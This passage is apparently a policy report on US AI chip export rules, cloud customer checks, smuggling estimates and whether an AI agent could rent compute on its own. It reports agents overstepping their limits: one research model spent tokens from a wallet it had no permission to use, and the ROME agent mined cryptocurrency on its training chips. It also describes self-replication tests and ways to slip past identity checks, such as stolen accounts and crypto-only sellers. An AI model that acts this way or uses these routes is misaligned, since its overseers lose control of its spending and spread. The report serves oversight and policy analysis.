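
The argument is weakest for a data center that had Chinese tenants before November 2026 and has changed nothing since, because it has exported nothing and its chips have the same use as before. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition a license would lift in such a case. But BIS has warned these operators that they may face restrictions on future exports if they continue without a license. An operator that wants to keep buying chips may comply regardless of how a court would rule, so courts may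 never decide the question.

### Researchers' proposals

Researchers had proposed customer checks for cloud providers several years before the rule. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim recommended that the US government require these checks for customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. Providers would verify these customers, keep records and report high-risk ones to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold as technology improved, so that the scheme never applied to most customers. Egan and Heim argued that controlling rentals was more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

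*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and seven colleagues, proposes four tasks for cloud providers: protecting models and data, keeping records, verifying what customers report and helping to enforce the law. A provider can do much of this without reading a customer's files. It already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them, and it can measure network traffic and power use. Thousands of chips running at full load for weeks while constantly exchanging data are probably training a large model. When chips serve a model to the public, their load rises and falls with demand.

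These signs show the scale of the work and often its type, but not its purpose. A provider can't tell from the power meter whether a large training run will produce a model that recommends films or one that finds software vulnerabilities, so it still has to ask the customer.

More recent work focuses on customers who split their purchases. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Egan warn that training methods which need less communication make "compute structuring" easier. The term comes from banking, where structuring means splitting a cash deposit to stay below a reporting limit. In 2001, Congress created a legal protection for American banks that share suspicions about a customer with each other. Cloud providers have no such protection, and competitors are unlikely to exchange customer lists without it.

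In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord identifies another difficulty: a threshold based only on training can miss some of what makes a system powerful, because developers can improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power when it runs. BIS avoided this problem by counting the capacity a tenant can use, whether for training or for running models.

| Scheme | Who is checked | From what size | Who receives the information |
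|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Foreign customers of American clouds | Any account | The provider, and the department for certain large training runs |
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Customers able to develop the most advanced models | A threshold that officials adjust | The provider, and the government for high-risk customers |
| Section 744.24, since 2026 | Customers of data centers outside the United States | 12 million TPP for barred companies | The chip seller, and BIS when it asks or receives a license application |

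The size column is a little misleading for section 744.24. A data center can't show that its barred customers use less than 12 million TPP until it knows which customers are barred, so it has to check who owns its smaller tenants too. It can reasonably ignore a tenant with one chip, unless it has hundreds of such tenants. Egan and Heim's scheme would cost less to run but would miss a company that splits up its demand. None of the three schemes would identify someone who has stolen another customer's account.

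### What providers ask of a customer

Apart from these rules, providers decide how much to ask customers. Most checks protect the provider from unpaid bills, so they tend to get stricter as more credit is at risk. The table summarises the practices that several well-known providers described in their terms and documentation in 2025, though individual companies differ.

| Type of provider | To open an account | To rent hundreds of accelerators | Payment |
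|---|---|---|---|
| Large clouds, such as Amazon and Google | Email address, phone number and payment card | Approval of a higher limit, usually a negotiated contract | Card or invoice |
| Smaller GPU clouds, such as Lambda and RunPod | Email address and means of payment | Usually a negotiated contract | Card or invoice, sometimes crypto |
| Marketplaces, such as Vast.ai | Email address and prepaid credit | Rarely possible in one place | Card or crypto |
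| Decentralised markets, such as Akash | A crypto wallet | Rarely possible in one place | Crypto, sometimes card |

At a large cloud provider, a new customer normally can't rent a server of eight H100s on the first day. Amazon, for example, sets the default limit for its most powerful accelerator servers at zero, so customers have to request an increase and may have to explain the intended use. This lets the provider review the account before renting out expensive hardware. But the staff who approve these requests mainly check for signs of fraud and whether capacity is available, and neither check gives them an obvious reason to refuse a well-funded front company.

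Smaller cloud providers compete partly on convenience. Someone who pays in advance can often start a machine within minutes, and the provider has little financial reason to ask who they are. The customer agrees to terms that forbid violating sanctions and export law, but accepting those terms doesn't verify the customer's identity or compliance. A provider renting out 1,000 chips for a year will ask many more questions, because it has to know whether the customer can pay.

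On a decentralised market, no single company owns the machines or has to approve the customer. A customer on Akash publishes a description of the machine they want, owners of suitable machines bid for the job, and the customer chooses one. A program on a blockchain holds the payment and releases it as the job runs. The owner sees a wallet address and the software the customer wants to run, and may never learn the customer's name. Some owners accept only certain customers, and some websites that provide access to the network ask for a card.

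These markets suit small jobs much better than large ones. An owner with one H100 server offers about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1% of the threshold. A customer could rent a hundred such servers from a hundred owners, but would have to train a model over ordinary internet connections on machines that strangers can switch off. Unless special hardware prevents it, the owners can also inspect what runs on their machines, a risk that a company with a valuable model would be reluctant to accept.

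It is hard to say how section 744.24 applies to a decentralised market. If the machines on the market count as "linked data centers", a hundred small owners could together exceed the threshold without any of them knowing. BIS holds whoever possesses the chips responsible, which works for a company with one building and a customer list, but nobody on a decentralised market has a complete customer list to give to a chip seller.

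### False identities and stolen accounts

A check that only compares documents with each other can miss a false identity. Charles Parks of Nebraska, for instance, opened accounts at two cloud providers in 2021 under several names and those of companies he had created. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn said he persuaded the providers to give him higher limits and let him pay later, used more than $3.5 million of computing power to mine cryptocurrency and never paid for it. He pleaded guilty in December 2024. At October 2026 prices, $3.5 million would rent about 220 H100s for the eight months his scheme lasted.

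Parks attracted attention because he did not pay. A barred company or a careful criminal would pay on time, and the provider's fraud department would have no reason to look at the account again. Better document checks help, but FinCEN warned banks in November 2024 that fraudsters were using AI-generated images to get through identity checks. Cloud providers that adopt banks' methods will face the same problem with less experience.

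A barred company usually takes less risk by renting through a real intermediary than by inventing one. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had used another Chinese company to buy an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and H100 chips, for 200,000 yuan (about $28,000). The purchase appeared in public tender documents, so the university evidently saw no need to hide it. Such a rental is far below the November threshold, and a provider would discover the real user only if it asked its reseller.

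Thieves can bypass customer checks by stealing accounts, because the provider has already verified the rightful owner. They often find passwords or access keys that programmers have accidentally published with their code. In 2023, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks described attackers who began using Amazon keys within five minutes of their exposure. Many thieves use the stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which makes money without the need to find customers. Others resell access to AI models at the victim's expense.

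The theft of a cloud account usually shows up in the bill or the pattern of use. If a small design firm that has never rented an accelerator suddenly starts 50 servers in another country, it will probably trigger an alert, and many providers would block the order because it exceeds the account's limit. A large company's account gives a thief higher limits and more ordinary activity to hide among, but large companies also tend to watch their spending. Stolen accounts are therefore useful for hours or days of computing, which may be enough for a criminal to run a model. Training a large model would require hundreds of chips for months, and the account's owner would have to overlook the bill every month.

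## Could an AI system buy compute on its own?

There is no publicly documented case of an AI system buying or renting computing power for itself without a person's instructions. In controlled tests, though, models have completed simplified versions of the steps this would take, and they did best at getting money and compute.

An AI system running outside its developer's control would need a computer to run on, and if nobody provided one, it would have to pay for one or take one. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent (an AI model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by browsing the web or running code) that earns money, rents servers with it and starts copies of itself there, so that switching off one server would not stop it. They acknowledge that no such agent exists yet, but consider it a near-term possibility. Customer checks might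 limit how far such an agent could spread if it had to prove its identity every time it rented a server.

### Five steps to a rented server

| Step | What could stop it | How the control can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Earning or receiving money | Identity checks by work platforms and exchanges, banks' reports of suspicious payments | Some payers need only a wallet address |
| Holding the money | Banks' KYC, a stablecoin issuer's power to freeze tokens | Anyone with a secret key can hold crypto |
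| Passing an identity check | KYC by the cloud provider or exchange | A helper or a stolen account supplies a real name |
| Renting | The provider's limits on new accounts | Some small sellers ask only for payment |
| Renewing | The provider can close the account | The agent can move to another provider |

Export licensing hardly matters for an AI system renting a small amount of compute. Section 744.24 applies only at 758 H100s or more and counts only the computing power of barred companies. An AI system has no headquarters, so it would not count as one. A license could matter if the system tried to buy chips abroad, because the exporter would have to name an end user.

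Qu and colleagues say an agent can fund itself once its expected revenue covers its operating costs:

expected revenue ≥ running the model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

At October's price, renting eight H100s costs about $22 an hour. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test resembling real freelance work, in which a leading agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects. If each job paid $100, an invented figure, an attempt would earn $2.50 on average, and the agent would need about nine attempts an hour to pay for the server alone. A freelance platform would probably notice a worker who failed 39 jobs out of 40. But the 2.5% result dates from 2025, and newer models very likely do better. At a 25% success rate, one attempt an hour would cover the rental.

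An agent also needs only one profitable niche. Qu and colleagues mention a developer who claimed that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which is less than half the weekly rent of a single H100. Someone could also fund an agent at the start and then lose interest in it.

The agent may not need to rent accelerators. It can run on a cheap ordinary server and pay another company for access to a model, and some of these companies accept crypto. This costs less, but the model's host can read the agent's requests and cut it off.

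### What the tests measured

The main evidence on these abilities comes from RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designed them to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. They include passing know-your-customer (KYC) checks for financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The institute normally ran each task ten times per model.

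Models did best at obtaining money and compute. They struggled with the later stages of replication, which are copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows a similar pattern in the institute's results for two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

A 60% success rate on separate tasks doesn't mean that an agent would complete the whole sequence 60% of the time. Suppose it has to get through four stages in a row and succeeds at each with a probability of 60%:

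0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%

An agent could try again after a failure, unless the failure had alerted someone. The institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions because its tasks were simplified and a real agent would also have to avoid detection. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could make AI systems hard to control. Three reviewers scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the only two studies they found had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not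 the probability of autonomous replication, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

Better evidence may be hard to get because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. A fully realistic test here could mean letting an agent deceive a real bank or cloud provider. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) still describes agents as incapable of fully autonomous replication with publicly available techniques, but it relies on the institute's 2025 work rather than a newer test.

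### Payment systems for agents

Companies have built payment systems for agents that shop with their owners' permission. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, now develops it. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user authorises a purchase by signing a "mandate", a digital document in which any later change can be detected. The user signs it on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not rely on a language model. AP2's designers require this because they treat the agent as a potential attacker.

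A user who will be away can sign an open mandate with conditions such as a budget, allowed payment methods and an expiry date. For example, the user might let the agent rent one H100 for a week for up to $500. The agent finds an offer and signs the order with its own key. The seller and the payment companies then check that the order meets the user's conditions and issue signed receipts. The seller can also require the user to come back and confirm the order.

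The customer is still the person whose card or account pays. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and usually hold its developers or operators liable. AP2 gives payment networks evidence of what the user approved, but does not specify how long anyone must keep that evidence or who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs in place of the user, so the seller has to trust that company to know its customers.

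The crypto exchange Coinbase took a different approach with x402, a payment system that lets an AI agent buy from a seller without an account. Coinbase's *x402 Whitepaper* argues that older payment systems are impractical for AI because they require manual setup and authorization. As the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes the process, the agent requests something from a server, which replies with a price and a payment address. The agent pays, usually in a stablecoin, and repeats its request with proof of payment. The server checks the proof and sends the product with a receipt.

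Coinbase says it has processed more than 100 million x402 payments. The figure shows that software can pay this way, but it doesn't show whether any of that software acted without an owner.

AP2 adds a point of control, but x402 used alone removes one, because the seller sees only a wallet address and not a legal customer. Wallet software can impose a spending limit, but whoever holds the key can use different software. Coinbase, which acts as a "facilitator" (a company that verifies and settles payments), could still refuse payments from a suspicious address. But a seller can do without a facilitator, according to Cloudflare, and a buyer can use a wallet that Coinbase doesn't provide. The payment also leaves a public record, and the stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze what is left in the wallet.

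AP2 and x402 can work together, and AP2's developers have published an example of an x402 payment made under a user's mandate. A cloud provider could therefore accept instant stablecoin payments and still require proof that a person had authorised them. At present, a seller who only wants to be paid has little reason to ask for that proof.

### Events outside the tests

A few real events resemble one of the five steps. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model working on a crypto trading app in June 2026. The model needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. After failing to get free ones, it spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real value, and the model rented no compute. The payment went through because a blockchain checks the key, not whether the person or program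 using it has permission.

ROME, an experimental agent from a laboratory associated with Alibaba, used graphics processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that nobody had instructed it to do so. The researchers attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful results. Mining can earn money, but ROME already had its chips and did not need to pass an identity check to use them. Security alerts from Alibaba Cloud's firewall exposed the activity, which suggests that a provider's monitoring of its machines can matter more than its customer records.

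Some developers are trying to build agents that support themselves. In February 2026, Sigil Wen claimed to have created the first AI that pays for its own existence and replicates without human intervention, using the payment protocol x402. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports the claim and a response from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin objected that such "sovereign" agents still depend on models run by centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody appears to have verified Wen's claim independently. Even if it is true, a person designed and launched the agent for this purpose.

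### Would identity checks hold it back?

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks may be a real barrier because an AI system can use a bank account only in the name of a person or company. A helper who lends the agent a name can keep the money, go to the police or end up in prison. Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to appear, but they accept that ordinary banking is difficult without a natural person's identity, so their design depends on crypto.

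The UK institute's results are the best evidence that KYC is weak. Models did best at obtaining money and compute, the tasks they should have done worst at if identity checks were the main obstacle. The tests were simplified, so this doesn't show how a real provider's checks would perform. An agent might also avoid the checks by using a stolen account, buying from a seller that asks only for payment, or hiring a person to help. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already pay people to do physical tasks.

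How much the checks matter depends partly on the size of the model. One that fits on a single server of eight H100s costs $15,800 a month to run, and its operator may be able to stay anonymous. Suppose instead that the model's weights take up 5 terabytes, an invented figure. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, so the model needs

5,000 ÷ 640 ≈ 8 servers

or 64 chips, for about $126,000 a month. The servers also have to exchange data over a fast network, so the agent can't easily rent them one at a time from eight small sellers. A provider that can supply all eight together is more likely to ask who the customer is. Newer chips have more memory and would reduce the number of servers. Identity checks are therefore a better defence against a copy of the largest models than against a smaller model that anyone can download.

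A check can also be useful without stopping every rental. In Qu and colleagues' model, a group of copies survives if new ones start faster than providers shut old ones down. Suppose each copy starts another every 30 days, and providers close each copy's account after 20 days on average. Each copy then starts an average of two-thirds of a new copy, so 100 copies would shrink to about 13 after five generations. If the accounts lasted 40 days, the same 100 would grow to about 420. These numbers are invented, but they show why a provider should check tenants again when they renew, not only at sign-up.

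Controls on compute purchases don't help if an AI system can get compute without buying it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which models replicated themselves and took over computers instead of renting them. An agent inside an AI company already has access to computers. METR, which evaluates AI models, concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents at leading developers plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge. A company has to rely on computer security and on monitoring its own machines to guard against these routes.

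## How much restricted compute gets through?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate. That would be about a third of the AI computing power in China. But the 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because smugglers hide their sales and researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

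Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's top speed at 8-bit operations by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An A100 counts as 0.315, AMD's MI325X as 1.32, and a B200 or B300 as about 2.5. The unit doesn't account for memory, so an H200 counts as 1 even though it reads its memory faster than an H100 does.

### Traces of a hidden trade

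A legal shipment should appear in two sets of trade statistics, as an export from one country and an import into another. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so an importer there has less reason to lie to customs than an exporter in Malaysia. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers costing about $30,000 per H100-equivalent, it would amount to

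$3.2 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 107,000 H100-equivalents

This estimate may be too high because the gap could include ordinary servers, and customs offices sometimes disagree about what goods are worth or where they came from. It may also be too low because it leaves out servers that smugglers declared as something else in both countries or sent by another route.

A surge in imports is weaker evidence. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts Malaysia's imports of graphics processors, which include Nvidia's accelerators, at $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. But Malaysia was building data centers at the time, and import figures don't show how many chips stayed in the country.

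Researchers can also count the chips named in public documents. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia over three years, worth $13.4 million in total, or enough to buy about 450 H100s. This method gives very low totals because few smugglers name restricted chips on customs forms.

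Sellers in China advertise more openly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. However, two brokers may advertise the same servers, and some may have nothing to sell. The listings also miss companies that smuggle chips for their own use, because those companies don't advertise.

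Interviews have similar problems, since traders may exaggerate to attract customers and the most careful ones don't talk to reporters. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The founder of a Chinese start-up estimated that China had over 100,000 H100s.

Finding a chip in a Chinese data center is the strongest proof that it arrived. On 30 November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers and that the customer had signed an agreement not to divert it. IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* reports that the security firm Lava identified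 32 B300s inside China Telecom's network through a monitoring tool left online without a password. These finds total only about 260 H100-equivalents. They are weak evidence of how many chips get through overall, because outsiders can rarely look inside a Chinese data center and mostly find the chips of careless operators.

Court records give the most precise quantities, but only for schemes that investigators caught, and often years later. Epoch AI combined these records with press investigations and counted about 282,000 H100-equivalents of allegedly diverted or missing chips. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of that total, and neither amount has been proved. Megaspeed's share is based on the gap between the at least 136,000 Nvidia processors it imported and the servers Nvidia found at its sites, which were equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted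 for, some of which could have been in storage or in transit. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* relays a report that Indonesian police later found empty racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary, but this doesn't show where any missing chips went.

### From traces to totals

Grunewald and Fist multiplied an estimated number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI later used much the same ranges for 2024, which were 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Near the middle of both ranges, the sum is

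75 sellers × 1,600 chips = 120,000 chips

The total runs from under 8,000 to 1.8 million, depending on where in both ranges the true values fall. A computer model draws thousands of random values from such ranges to estimate which totals are most likely. Grunewald and Fist arrived at a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of more than 12,500 if smugglers made a concerted effort.

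In this estimate about two-thirds of the chips were H100s or H200s and the rest mostly A100s, so the conversion is

140,000 × (0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.315) ≈ 108,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it counted sellers the way CNAS had and assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. For the second, it started from the alleged diversions, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never arrived, and scaled them up for undiscovered schemes. This gave 530,000 H100-equivalents.

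The second estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). There is no good reason to think that chip smuggling is detected as often as tax evasion. If 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, which is roughly what Epoch AI's median implies, the total smuggled would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%.

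The table gives the main estimates in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI converted them, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

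Most of the increase in 2025 comes from newer chips. Epoch AI's median rose from 169,000 chips to 280,000, but it assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells:

280,000 × (0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 490,000 H100-equivalents

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI's count of sellers follows CNAS too. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller trades, all three are wrong in the same direction.

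A newer allegation would raise the known total considerably. In November 2026, The Information reported that a network around Megaspeed and its former executive Alice Huang had moved about 240,000 chips to China, mostly H100s and H200s. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* values the network's purchases at around $7.5 billion, or about $31,000 per chip, a normal price. If so, the network moved more than twice the 111,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI lists for Megaspeed.

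Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Reuters could not verify the allegation, and that the network allegedly both shipped hardware to China and provided computing power from Southeast Asia. The 240,000 may therefore include chips that stayed abroad, such as those Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Tom's Hardware reports $4.6 billion of imports by Megaspeed from 2023 to 2025, while NDTV, citing the Financial Times, reports the same amount by Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix in about a year. Adding the two figures may count the same servers twice.

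None of these estimates covers smuggled memory. According to IBTimes UK, brokers get restricted high-bandwidth memory attached to weak processors and declare the package as an uncontrolled chip. Workshops in China then heat the package until the memory comes off. One broker put the price at about $4,000 per memory stack, and an accelerator needs six to eight stacks. The article relies on anonymous traders and includes no estimate of how much memory is smuggled this way. If the practice is common, some chips counted as Chinese-made contain smuggled memory.

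### Approved, shipped and installed

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published data on export licenses for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips there between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* identifies them as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

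If all the chips were H200s, the approvals would equal about 880,000 H100s. The rule printed in the Federal Register in January limits eligible chips to a TPP below 21,000, or 1.33 H100-equivalents each, so the total can't exceed

879,868 × 1.33 ≈ 1.17 million H100-equivalents

In six months, BIS approved more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had delivered in two years. But very little of it seems to have arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In the committee's data, large orders for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Didi are marked "not shipped" (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

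China can also block sales that the United States has licensed. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Delivered chips may still sit unused until a building, power and network equipment are ready. Neither government has published how many of the licensed chips are installed and running.

Chinese factories add less compute than these approvals would. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. That is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, at 2.5 per B300. The institute estimated American production at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or about 17 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

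Renting is the hardest channel to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts chips that cloud companies don't offer to the public, which leaves about 9 million for rent to all customers. If Chinese companies rented only 7% of these, they would have as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks they got from smugglers. They also use chips that their foreign subsidiaries bought while the headquarters test was in doubt. One anonymous industry source put the number of these chips in the hundreds of thousands.

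Epoch AI's figures imply that China has roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents of computing power. About 1.2 million of that was imported legally or made in China, including about 220,000 from H20s, and the other 660,000 was smuggled. The 1.2 million is derived from Epoch's comparison of the alleged diversions, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, to China's legal imports and domestic production, which it puts at four times as much.

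| Channel | H100-equivalents | What the number counts | Share of computing power in China, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling, 2024–2025 | 660,000 | Estimated arrivals | About 35% |
| H20s, 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | Legal imports | About 12% |
| Other legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 980,000 | Chips acquired | About 53% |
| H200-class licenses, December 2025 to May 2026 | 880,000–1.17 million | Approvals, with few shipments | Practically none |
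| Huawei production, 2026 | 155,000–400,000 | Forecast output | Not yet made |
| Renting abroad | Unknown part of 9 million | Chips on the world rental market | None, because the chips are abroad |

Smuggling would supply about a fifth of the total under Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000, and more than half under its high estimate. The shares for 2026 will differ if the licensed chips ever arrive, because a company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for them, though it would still need one to get a B300.

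### What black-market prices suggest

Prices offer a separate check on how often smugglers lose their goods. Suppose a smuggler pays $100 for each chip and customs officers seize a share q of the shipments. The smuggler has to earn back the cost of every chip from the share that gets through, 1 − q. To break even, the markup has to be

q ÷ (1 − q)

If officers seize 10% of the chips, the smuggler sells 90 of every 100 and needs a markup of 10 ÷ 90, or 11%, to break even. If they seize a third, the markup has to be 50%. If the markup is known, the same calculation gives the largest loss it could cover.

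| Sale | Cost | Resale price | Markup | Seizure rate at which the smuggler breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 4,800 chips | $180 million | $230 million | 28% | 22% |
| Order of about 2,000 chips | About $50 million | $103 million | 106% | 51% |
| One B300 system, 2026 | $600,000 | Over four times as much | Over 300% | Over 75% |

The first two rows use prices that Epoch AI collected, and the last uses prices from the Financial Times report mentioned earlier. Epoch AI considers 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price a typical resale price. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not much more expensive than legal ones in the United States, and that sellers delivered within weeks. Smugglers could not have offered such prices if they had been losing much of their stock.

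A high markup may reflect buyers competing for scarce chips rather than officers seizing many of them, and the known seizures are small. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers announced that they had seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million that had been declared as electric components. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that they linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one with 72 servers in June. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the syndicate's losses at over $25 million. The unexplained trade between Malaysia and China averaged $1.6 billion a year in 2024 and 2025. If the 2026 flow was similar, the officers seized less than 2% of it, and a 2% markup would have covered the loss.

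The sum leaves out every cost except the lost chips. Smugglers also pay for front companies, freight and false papers, and a bank that freezes an account may hold the takings from several shipments. If these other costs average a share c of the purchase price, the break-even markup becomes

(q + c) ÷ (1 − q)

With 10% of chips seized and other costs of 20%, both invented figures, the smuggler needs a markup of 33%, instead of the 11% that would cover seizures alone. Prison is harder to put into a formula, because a smuggler who expects to go to prison may not take the job at any markup. But the Chinese buyers and many of the brokers live where American agents can't arrest them.

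Nvidia says diverted servers get no support or software updates, Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. This should lower the price buyers are willing to pay, but judging by the B300 price, some seem to want the chips enough to do without support.

### BIS's budget and staff

BIS's budget was $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked Congress to raise it by 64%, to $313 million, for the following year. In January 2026, the agency was set to get $235 million, a 23% increase, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The money has to cover licensing and enforcement for every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, Epoch AI's median estimate implies that about $10 billion worth of chips reached China illegally each year, over 40 times the new budget.

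Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in mid-2025. BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff in May 2024. It carried out more than 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in 2023, but these covered all kinds of controlled goods. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also limit what its officers can investigate inside China.

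Enforcement has become more active since then. The Justice and Commerce Departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. BIS agents also inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and questioned Alice Huang, who was its chief executive. But the November rule gives BIS more license applications to review, and staff can't inspect data centers while they review applications.

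If BIS published more of what it knows, outsiders could better judge how well this works. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the November rule lists five countries as diversion risks without giving the evidence for each. Researchers will have trouble telling whether diversion through Malaysia falls after the rule unless someone publishes how much there was before.

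### Nvidia's claim that there was no evidence

The weight of AI servers does little to prevent smuggling when smugglers use ordinary air freight, as the 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport show. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that he once argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 metric tons and would not fit in a pocket or backpack.

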